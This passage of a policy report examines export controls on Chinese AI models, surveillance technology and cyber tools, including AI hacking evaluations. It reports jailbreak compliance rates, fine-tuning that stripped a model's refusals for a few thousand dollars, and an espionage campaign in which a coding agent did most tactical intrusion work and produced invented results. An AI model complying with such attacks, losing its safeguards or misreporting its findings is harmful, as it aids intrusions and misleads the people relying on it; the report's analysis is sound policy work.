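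The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. Users can reduce this bias by retraining the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 censored topics. The bias may never show in a customer-service assistant that discusses only refunds, but a school or a news organisation would have reason to care about it.

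Weak safeguards are the best-documented problem, and the one least specific to China. In the government's test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. But when Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them and Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model, blocked only 4 per cent. The House investigation cites a later experiment on the newest model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in which testers cut the refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

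These safeguard results are a weak argument for a procurement ban, because a criminal who wants a model without restrictions can download one whether or not Airbnb uses it. The findings on insecure code and hijacked agents are more relevant, since the buyer and its customers bear those risks. But those findings come from models released in 2025, so a buyer in December 2026 would need new tests of the version it plans to use, as the chairs recommend.

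### Costs and enforcement

Opponents of a ban say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Chinese industry experts made this argument in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the price gap supports them. At the January prices, a company using 100 billion tokens a month would pay $120,000 for Kimi K2.5 and $481,000 for GPT-5.2. The difference would shrink if American developers released better open models.

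Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, answers that companies will always neglect security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This is a fair reason for government to set rules where outsiders would bear the damage, as in a power grid, but a weaker reason to regulate AI that recommends restaurants.

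The other objection is that restrictions on models would be hard to enforce. The chairs themselves point out that a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product, which makes it much harder to trace than a radio on a phone mast. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know they were using a Moonshot model. A bill of materials would help if suppliers filled it in honestly, and those with federal contracts have a reason to, because they could lose them. Washington has no comparable leverage over a small software company with no government customers.

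Regulators would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of Meta's Llama to reproduce some of R1's reasoning, but most of those models' training came from an American developer. Perplexity, an American company, retrained R1 itself, which is mostly DeepSeek's work. A rule that covered every model derived from a Chinese one could reach thousands of products whose makers have never dealt with a Chinese company, while a rule that covered only original releases would be easy to evade by retraining.

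Chinese models are easier to replace than Huawei equipment. DoorDash told investigators that it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately, though replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Downloaded weights also keep working without help from China. Dependence is mainly a risk for access to future versions, because developers can tighten their licence terms and China has proposed export controls on its most advanced models.

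### What a licence is worth when the buyer's government says no

In July 2025 Lutnick said the administration wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Each government sees the other's dependence as a source of power, so each has begun to limit its own dependence.

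This weakens the export licence as a bargaining tool. Beijing had already told its companies to do without most imported H200s, so withdrawing the licences would have deprived China of little that it was not prepared to give up. Washington could have made a stronger threat if China had come to rely on the chips. The financial return was also small. A 25 per cent charge on $2.4 billion of sales is $600 million, compared with $6 billion if all ten approved buyers had each imported 100,000 chips at the same price.

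Washington keeps some leverage, because Chinese companies evidently still want Nvidia's chips, and Beijing might respond differently if offered the much faster Blackwell generation. Beijing also gains leverage, because admitting 10,000 chips at a time lets it help its developers through a shortage without giving up Huawei's protected market, and it can offer Nvidia larger orders as a reward.

American bans on Chinese models would have a similar effect on Beijing's proposed licences. A defence contractor that has never used Qwen loses nothing if Alibaba's next model stays in China. Airbnb, which uses Qwen, might have to pay more or accept an older version. Beijing's leverage therefore depends on how many American companies rely on Chinese models when it restricts access to them.

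## Surveillance tools and human-rights licensing

Governments restrict exports of surveillance tools mainly to protect people in the buyer's country from the buyer, whereas they usually restrict exports to protect their own country from a rival. *Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation*, a legal article on the European Union's rules, calls this a departure from the traditional logic of export control. An official reviewing a sale to a foreign police force has to judge how that force treats its own citizens, rather than the military risk considered in a chip sale.

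### What AI adds to surveillance

Police have had cameras and wiretaps for decades, but never enough officers to watch and listen to everything. A face-recognition program finds each face in a video and turns it into a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It reports a match when a list is close enough to one on file. If the system keeps these lists, an officer can use one photograph of a protester to find every camera that person passed in the last month.

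The errors also grow with scale. Suppose a city's cameras capture a million faces a day, the police compare each one with a watch list of 1,000 people, and the program wrongly matches one pair in a million. It then produces

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 false alarms a day

A police force that answers to independent courts has to check these matches before it arrests anyone. One that doesn't can detain people first.

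Other programs link different kinds of records. In Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a police platform combined data on people's movements, phones and households, and flagged some people for using unusual amounts of electricity.

Language models can sort messages by meaning instead of by keyword. If an analyst reads 1,000 messages a day, reading 10 million in a day takes 10,000 analysts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would process the same messages for about $1,200 at its January 2026 price, assuming 100 tokens per message.

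The same surveillance product can be used to manage traffic or to repress people. A city may buy cameras to read number plates and catch speeding drivers. In 2023 Iranian police used cameras to identify women who weren't wearing headscarves in cars, and sent warnings to the cars' owners. Police can switch from one use to the other long after the sale, so an export control based only on the product's technical features can't distinguish between them.

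### Who sells to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, identified 1,636 deals in face-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. They began with 1,300 sources from a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and confirmed AI deals in 313 of them. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report, and of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. Software picked out the seller, buyer and year, and people checked the entries.

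China had slightly more of these deals than the United States, 250 to 215. The economists found that, compared with trade in other advanced technologies such as robots and genomic products, China is unusually likely to export surveillance AI, and autocracies and weak democracies are unusually likely to import it, especially from China. American exports show no such political leaning.

These governments were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies or for other technologies, and imports did not rise before the unrest began, so the unrest probably prompted the purchases. The purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions, but that doesn't show that the cameras caused it, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason.

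The data come largely from company announcements and count each deal equally, whatever its size. Bosch's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau and Huawei's "safe city" project in Laos each count as one deal. American companies may also avoid announcing sales to autocracies, though the results were similar when the economists excluded American exports from the comparison.

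Judging by the study's averages, Western controls could still matter. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States, so nearly two thirds involved sellers from other countries.

Some European companies have sold surveillance technology to China. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, had won a contract to supply face recognition to the Shanghai police. It also found that Sweden's Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese police networks, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold emotion-recognition software to Chinese institutions, including some linked to the police. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM's agents had sold its i2 program, which links records, to police in Xinjiang during the 2010s.

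Surveillance tools are also sold for fighting crime. In one Israeli sale in the trade data, the seller advertised its software as helping Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

### How the EU's rule works

The European Parliament and Council's Dual-Use Regulation (2021) defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Such items work by tapping, gathering or examining the data in computer and telecoms systems.

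The EU's control list already names several such items, including phone-interception systems and spyware, and exporters always need a licence for these. Face recognition has no entry of its own, so it comes under Article 5, which covers unlisted items. Suppose a French company wants to sell face-search software to a foreign police force. It may need a licence in any of three situations:

1. The French authorities inform the company that the software is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. This resembles an American is-informed letter.
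2. The company's own checks make it aware that the buyer intends such a use. It must then notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
3. France has passed a stricter national law that requires a licence when the company merely has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes information on such laws so that exporters can find them.

If France requires a licence for a sale, it must normally tell the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The other states have 30 working days to review the information, or up to 60 in exceptional cases, but they don't have to require a licence too. The Commission publishes an EU-wide notice only if all the member states agree that essentially identical sales need a licence, so a single state can prevent publication.

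If France refuses the licence and a German company later proposes essentially the same sale to the same buyer, the German authorities must consult France before deciding. They may still approve the sale, but they must explain why to the other states and the Commission. The French refusal stays on record unless France revokes it, and France must review it within three years.

One state's national list can also affect exporters in other states. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that Germany and Spain list data-retention systems, which store surveillance data for later use. An Italian company exporting an item on Germany's published list needs a licence too, but only if the Italian authorities tell it that the item may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights.

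One state can veto another's export licence only when the items are stored on its territory. If a French company applies to export equipment stored in the Netherlands, the Dutch authorities generally have ten working days to object, and their objection binds France. The veto is little help with software, because the company can keep it on a server in France.

### Where face recognition falls

The Commission issued guidelines on Article 5 in October 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), the text that member states approved, explain that a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was its main purpose, even if it has others. Surveillance is covert when people can't objectively expect it.

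| Product | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Video cameras filming public places, even at high resolution | Not covered |
| Face recognition for checking a person's identity | Not automatically covered |
| Face or emotion recognition that can analyse stored video | May be covered, if designed mainly for covert surveillance |
| Cameras and AI working together as one system | The whole system may be covered |

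SIPRI points out that the third row is difficult to apply to face recognition, because many of the most worrying uses rely on cameras that everyone can see, which makes the surveillance hard to call covert. Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can still count as covert if the police use the data for a purpose people weren't told about. Identifying protesters with traffic cameras might therefore qualify, but a vendor could still argue that it designed the system mainly for traffic.

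The guidelines also define "aware" narrowly, as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A mere possibility is not enough. The American definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the same doubts about a customer could trigger a duty in the United States but not in the European Union. Exporters must still look for warning signs, including advertising for covert surveillance, misuse of a similar product elsewhere, and a buyer's close ties to a repressive government.

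### Licences, refusals and missing details

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest figures, which cover 2024. Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. They granted 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 per cent of decisions. In 2023 they had granted 330 and refused 20, or about 6 per cent.

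These figures provide little information about AI. Interception systems accounted for 233 applications, communication-monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18. The remaining 23 or so covered everything else, including any face-recognition systems subject to Article 5. SIPRI concluded in October 2024 that exporters and governments had made only limited use of the article, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it.

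The refusal rate is also hard to interpret. A low rate may mean officials approve nearly everything, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the Commission publishes the types of item and the destinations separately. It says combining them could identify exporters, because there are so few, or help competitors take the sales that a stricter state refuses.

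For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 member states to try to fill the gap, and seven supplied their data. Bulgaria had licensed interception systems, intrusion software or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Security researchers had already documented Azerbaijan's surveillance of journalists and activists, and Rwanda has used spyware on dissidents. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) followed up with Bulgarian records naming Circles, a phone-surveillance company whose licensed destinations included Azerbaijan and Bahrain.

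These products were listed, so the exporters needed permission. The cases therefore show a weakness in the licensing decisions, which a longer control list would not fix. The regulation requires governments to consider human rights, but it does not require them to refuse permission because of a poor record.

The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation, as the law requires. The review covers respect for fundamental rights and the burden on legitimate trade (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*). A trade official has said it will examine the surveillance controls, as Yang (2026) reports in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input*. The public consultation closed on 15 October (Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*). The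 Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions or proposed any changes to Article 5.

### Blacklists and an unfinished rule in the United States

The United States has relied more on naming companies than on defining products. In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, mostly police, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS added more surveillance companies in 2020. In March 2023 it stated explicitly that protecting human rights was a ground for listing, and added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang.

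A listing restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, but not what it can sell. Hikvision can still supply cameras to a police force in Africa if it finds the parts elsewhere. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023, so the listing evidently did not do it crippling damage.

US export controls have long covered fingerprint analysers as crime-control items, but they have no equivalent entry for face-recognition systems. In July 2024 BIS proposed adding one for systems specially designed for mass surveillance, such as those that scan crowds, but not for those that unlock a phone or a door. The same package would have restricted sales of listed items to police and security services in arms-embargoed countries.

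The Biden administration never finalised the proposal, and the Trump administration does not appear to have revived it. An American company can therefore generally sell face-recognition software to a foreign police force without a licence, unless the buyer is on a restricted list, the country is under embargo or another entry covers the product. Since October 2020, BIS has considered human rights in nearly all licence applications, but that policy does not apply to sales that need no licence.

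The suspension of BIS's affiliates rule also weakens the blacklist, because for now the list does not automatically cover unlisted subsidiaries of the Chinese surveillance companies.

### Parts, cloud services and the exporter's judgement

A police force can assemble a surveillance system from parts that are not individually subject to export controls. It might buy cameras from Sweden and servers from Germany, then hire a local company to add face recognition. Under the EU guidelines, exporters should consider whether their product could become part of an abusive system, but Article 5 applies only if the part itself was designed for covert surveillance. Network equipment that inspects the contents of internet traffic can fall outside Article 5 because companies also use it to block attacks.

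Tools for extracting data from phones raise a similar problem. Sweden's licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the EU definition if they were not specially designed for covert surveillance. The Swedish company MSAB exported them to India every year from 2023, according to trade data, but the EU need not include these sales in its surveillance statistics. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian police had misused the tools.

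Export rules are even harder to apply to cloud services. The EU counts "making available" software electronically to someone abroad as an export, which may be broader than the American rule. But if a foreign police force uploads a photograph to a company's server in Amsterdam and receives a name, it is unclear whether the company has made its software available or only supplied the name.

In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services the next month. The company could act quickly because it controlled the servers, but it acted under its own terms of service, after journalists exposed an arrangement that no licensing authority had stopped.

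Like data-centre operators, exporters have a reason not to look too closely at their customers, because the evidence they are meant to report under Article 5 could lose them a sale. Germany's export authority warns that deliberately avoiding such evidence may count as awareness, but an official would first have to learn about the sale.

Even when a government examines a sale, others may dispute its conclusion. Poland told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the export to Rwanda and found no risk of human-rights violations, but Human Rights Watch saw a serious risk in Rwanda's record. The Commission can't settle such a dispute because member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports", as it told Human Rights Watch (2026).

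Exporting governments also use these tools at home. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Many other EU members would call that use repressive, yet Hungary, like them, must assess the risk of repression abroad when it licenses exports. In the same year American immigration officers began identifying people with a face-recognition app on their phones. A government that uses the technology itself can find it hard to argue that it is too dangerous for foreign buyers, even if it has better courts and stricter rules than they do. Its own purchases also help keep the vendors in business.

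### Sales that controls have changed

Controls have nevertheless changed some companies' behaviour. In October 2020 the Israeli company Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, announced it would stop selling to China and Hong Kong because of a change in American regulations. Hong Kong police had used its tools on protesters' phones. The controls made the tools harder to get, but The Intercept later reported that mainland police were still buying them through resellers.

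BIS had more success with Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment inspects internet traffic. In February 2024, BIS put Sandvine on the Entity List because Egypt's government had used the equipment to monitor and censor the web. By October the company had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24, and BIS removed it from the list. Unlike Hikvision, Sandvine evidently needed American suppliers and customers enough to give up much of its business elsewhere.

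Hikvision made a smaller concession in late 2024, when it ended contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang. By then the cameras had been in place for years, and more than a year had passed since BIS listed the subsidiaries that carried out the contracts.

The strongest objection to licensing is that a refused customer will buy from China instead. The trade study makes that plausible for autocracies, since China already sells to them readily. But the study doesn't test what happens after a refusal, and its data end in 2021, the year Article 5 took effect. Switching suppliers also costs money, because a police force has to retrain its staff and may have to replace equipment that works only with the first vendor's software.

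The objection is much stronger for face recognition than for specialised network equipment. Many companies sell face-recognition programs, and a competent programmer can build a basic one from free code. Licensing can still deny a government the best product and the engineers who would install and maintain it, which matters most if the government has no such engineers of its own.

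## Cyber tools that serve both attack and defence

Software engineers often have to break into a program before they can fix it. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, because vendors tend to ignore warnings without proof. Criminals can use the same exploit against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Governments agreed in 2013 to control some of the tools and know-how behind such programs, but the United States took more than eight years to turn that agreement into a workable rule.

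### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

Britain and France led the effort, according to Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016), as human-rights groups were pressing governments to stop sales of surveillance technology to repressive states. The intended target was spyware such as FinFisher, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. FinFisher had allegedly been used on 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human-rights lawyers and politicians.

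The Wassenaar members called such programs "intrusion software". Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) gives the first half of the definition: software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or make the device follow outside instructions. The members controlled the systems and programs specially designed to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, which would have made any traveller with an infected phone an exporter.

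The European Union adopted the entry in October 2014 (Export Law Blog, *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules*, 2015). BIS (2015) proposed an American version the following May.

The control on know-how caused most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes an exploit to prove it. The explanation that the German engineers need is also know-how for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might have needed a licence to send it. Discussing it with an Indian colleague in the same office could have counted as a deemed export. To use the exemption for published information, the researcher would have had to publish the flaw before anyone could repair it.

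To reassure researchers, BIS director Randy Wheeler said that finding and studying flaws would remain free of controls, but that the "development, testing, evaluating and productizing of an exploit" would be controlled, according to the security news site Threatpost. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, answered that researchers use the same tools to build an academic proof as to build an exploit for sale, and that the only difference between the two is the price tag.

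The draft also went further than the Wassenaar text required. The EFF pointed out that Britain had adopted the same text without trying to control exploits. The law firm Steptoe noted that BIS would disallow most licence exceptions for these products, including the one for encryption. Defense Daily reported that members of Congress had warned the rule could slow the disclosure of flaws.

BIS received nearly 300 comments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reports that multinational companies as well as security firms were alarmed, since both depend on researchers in several countries working together. BIS never finalised the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

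In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt know-how from export controls when it is shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for repairing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on programs, mainly to those that create, deliver or give commands to intrusion software. The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, which cannot be determined from an exploit's code.

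BIS wrote the amended entry into American law in October 2021, effective March 2022, and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. It lets companies export intrusion tools to most countries without applying for a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the tools on a system without its owner's permission. The exception excludes most government buyers and many private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, although researchers may still report flaws to private companies there.

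Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products there to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. An American researcher can lawfully warn a Chinese router maker about a flaw, but the company must then tell its government, quite possibly before fixing the flaw.

### Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware is easier to separate from research because the vendor sells a finished service for hacking phones. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* links it to the phones of family members and associates of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018.

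In November 2021 BIS put NSO on the Entity List, stating that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists, activists and officials. The listing cut NSO off from American suppliers, and within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts. NSO survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. A lawsuit by WhatsApp may have restricted NSO's operations more directly, because the judge ordered the company in October 2025 to stop targeting WhatsApp users.

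Listing one company does little to restrain the others. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that British intelligence believes about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. The advocacy group Freedom House has identified 48 governments that pursue exiles and dissidents abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address this wider market. Its April 2025 code of practice for states (Pall Mall Process, 2025) asks governments to consider the risk of repression when they license exports, and to limit each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose. It also asks them not to hinder legitimate security work, which seems to reflect security researchers' objections to proposed export controls in 2015. The code also covers governments' own use of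 the tools, including independent oversight.

The code is voluntary. The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 supporting governments at the launch, and Panagiotopoulos counted 27 in July 2026. Spain had not joined, nor had Israel and India, where important vendors are based. States that break their promises face no penalty. Alexandra Paulus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Panagiotopoulos that the code becomes "a mere declaration of intent" without a way to hold states to account.

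A second code, for companies, was due at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026. The Record had reported criticism that the firms taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, were not the ones causing concern. But critics fear that a company like NSO, if invited, could use the process to repair its reputation and soften the sanctions against it. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions. The worst vendors may therefore have no part in the code and no reason to follow it.

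### Hacking ability inside a general product

The Wassenaar entry and the spyware measures were both written for tools built to break into computer systems. An AI model that writes good software can also find flaws in software, and its developer may sell it mainly to programmers, lawyers and schools. Such a model does not easily fit a control on products "specially designed" for intrusion. A government could put the model on its control list anyway, but the control would then also cover a great deal of ordinary office work.

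Anthropic reports that a 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, used its coding agent, a general-purpose product, against about thirty targets. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at only a few decision points.

Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output also included overstated findings and invented results, so the hackers had to check it. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's estimate of how the work was divided, and does not mean the group became five or ten times as effective.

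Controlled tests show the trend more clearly. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on models' attempts to attack a simulated company network. Eighteen months earlier the best public models had made almost no progress. Now the best completed more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt, though none finished it. The NCSC added that the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect, which helps organisations that monitor their networks.

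### What the July 2026 test of Kimi K3 found

Four months later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 using two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first, ExploitBench, tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and awards credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not reach the final and most serious stage on any of the flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

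The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker can try again, and at a true rate of 10 per cent, seven independent attempts would give a better-than-even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52). The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the rate against a well-run company would be much lower.

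To measure the most the closed American models could do, the testers switched off the system-level safeguards that are on for customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it overstates the advantage a hacker would gain by subscribing to an American model instead of downloading Kimi K3.

### Newer results and a shrinking lead

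AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of two earlier Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It also found the open models cheaper. One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. AISI cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jump in ability it saw in April 2026 when testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

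By the autumn, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at producing exploits. Z.ai released the model on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison on ExploitBench, in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the rates were 4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 6 per cent for Mythos Preview.

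Anthropic has an interest in showing that Chinese open models are dangerous, but CAISI's result is consistent with Anthropic's. The centre rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber work it had evaluated, about four months behind the best American models. Those models have improved since, so they still lead, but by August anyone could download an ability that only closed models had in April.

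### The defender's dilemma

A government that keeps such a model from attackers usually also keeps it from many defenders. When OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder. A defender in that position has to give a model the intruder's code and ask how it works, and a closed model's filters could easily misclassify this as a request from the intruder.

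Defenders can gain a lot from these models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes are not keeping up with discoveries. Xinhua relays a Financial Times report that an Italian start-up used AI models to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's laptop operating system in three weeks, but could not report them because Apple had capped submissions. Apple set the cap because AI tools were flooding its reviewers with reports of flaws that did not exist. Even so, a recent Apple update contained about five times as many security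 fixes as earlier ones.

Even a finished repair may come too late for some users. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, had to issue emergency updates for two severe flaws that AI teams had helped find and verify. According to APPSO's *PHP爆雷引发全球紧急“拔网线”，别指望AI 拯救互联网* (2026), those involved had planned to publish the details on 22 October, but two days earlier a post on a programmers' forum revealed that the flaws existed. The Dutch government took its citizens' login system offline, and Finland and several large Japanese websites also suspended services. Old versions of PHP got no repair, so sites that still run them remain exposed.

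The benefits are also uneven. A bank with a large security team can use a new model within days. A small hospital with old software and one technician faces the same stronger attackers, but even with access to the model, it would lack the staff to install the patches.

### Four rules for a model that finds flaws

Governments and developers have four main options when a model is clearly better at hacking than anything the public can use.

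| Rule | Who may use the model | Effect on defenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody outside the developer and perhaps the government | They lose the tool | A foreign developer may release an equal within months |
| Vetted access | Organisations on a list | Those on the list gain, the rest wait | Somebody must choose, and small or foreign defenders are easy to overlook |
| Early access for a fixed time | Listed defenders first, then everyone | They get a head start on repairs | Repairs may take longer than the head start |
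| General release with safeguards | Everyone, for requests the filters allow | Most can use it, but filters block some honest work | Users look for ways round the filters |

A ban makes sense only if the developer cannot prevent serious misuse in any other way. Banning Mythos Preview would have kept its abilities from the public for about four months, until GLM-5.3 appeared, and American defenders would have lacked them during that time. After that, a ban on one country's model mostly helps its competitors.

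Vetted access does better because a few recipients can protect many people. If Google uses a restricted model to repair Chrome, a clinic in Lyon gets the repair with its next update. But this doesn't help with software the clinic wrote itself or bought from a small French supplier, and neither the clinic nor the supplier is likely to be on an American list of approved users. Adding organisations to the list closes some of these gaps, but each new member has staff who could misuse the model or lose their passwords.

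Early access adds an end date to the restriction. AISI treats the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, which also suggests how long the restriction should last. Google's researchers normally give vendors 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. If open models are four months behind, a defender has about 30 days to find a flaw and still leave the vendor the full 90. A restriction much longer than four months would inconvenience honest users without keeping the ability from attackers, while a much shorter one would end before many repairs were ready.

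General release with safeguards reaches the most defenders, including those who would be left off a list of approved users. But a request to find a software flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Stricter filters therefore block more attackers but also more honest programmers, as happened when Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards. Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by verifying professional users and relaxing the filters for them, though this requires some of the vetting that general release avoids.

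The rules work best in sequence. A developer could begin with vetted access for the makers of the most widely used software, extend it to smaller and foreign defenders over the following weeks, and release the model with safeguards before open models catch up. This schedule fails if the next open model arrives early or if vendors cannot repair flaws as fast as defenders report them. The second problem has already appeared at Apple, and funding the people who maintain shared software would do more to solve it than any licence.

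### China's categories and America's lists

China's October 2026 draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and would require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of flaws, 央视新闻 reports. The control on finding flaws is presumably weaker because finding them also helps defenders.

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires exporters to register, naming the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. A Beijing security company that licenses its flaw-finding system to a Brazilian bank would have to register the deal with the ministry now, and would need permission once the final catalogue takes effect.

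The United States has relied more on choosing recipients, as it did with the partner lists for Mythos and GPT-5.6. A list can include a defender and exclude an attacker with the same technical needs, which a category of technology cannot do. But officials can change a list without explanation, and a company outside it has no published standard to meet. China at least publishes its categories in advance and applies them to every destination, though officials will still have discretion over licences for finding flaws.

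The Chinese distinction works for a specialised product that only finds flaws or only exploits them, but it works badly for a general model, which uses much the same skill for both. The catalogue's distinction between know-how and finished products is also hard to apply to cyber tools. A solar panel is clearly separate from the process that makes it, but a program that searches for flaws is both the product and much of the know-how.

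Open release is the hardest case for both countries to regulate. GLM-5.3 would stay available under the Chinese draft because its weights are already public. Z.ai could not lawfully publish a more capable successor if officials classed it as technology for generating malicious code. If they classed it as an ordinary large model instead, it could get an automatic licence, and the prohibition would not cover the most capable tool in the country. If an American developer published comparable weights, a list of trusted partners would no longer restrict access.

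## Why allies and third countries do not apply the same controls

An export control achieves little if another country will supply the same chip, machine or model. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies handled this problem through a joint committee. No body today has that committee's power, so Washington has had to negotiate with individual governments or apply American law to their companies.

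### From COCOM to Wassenaar

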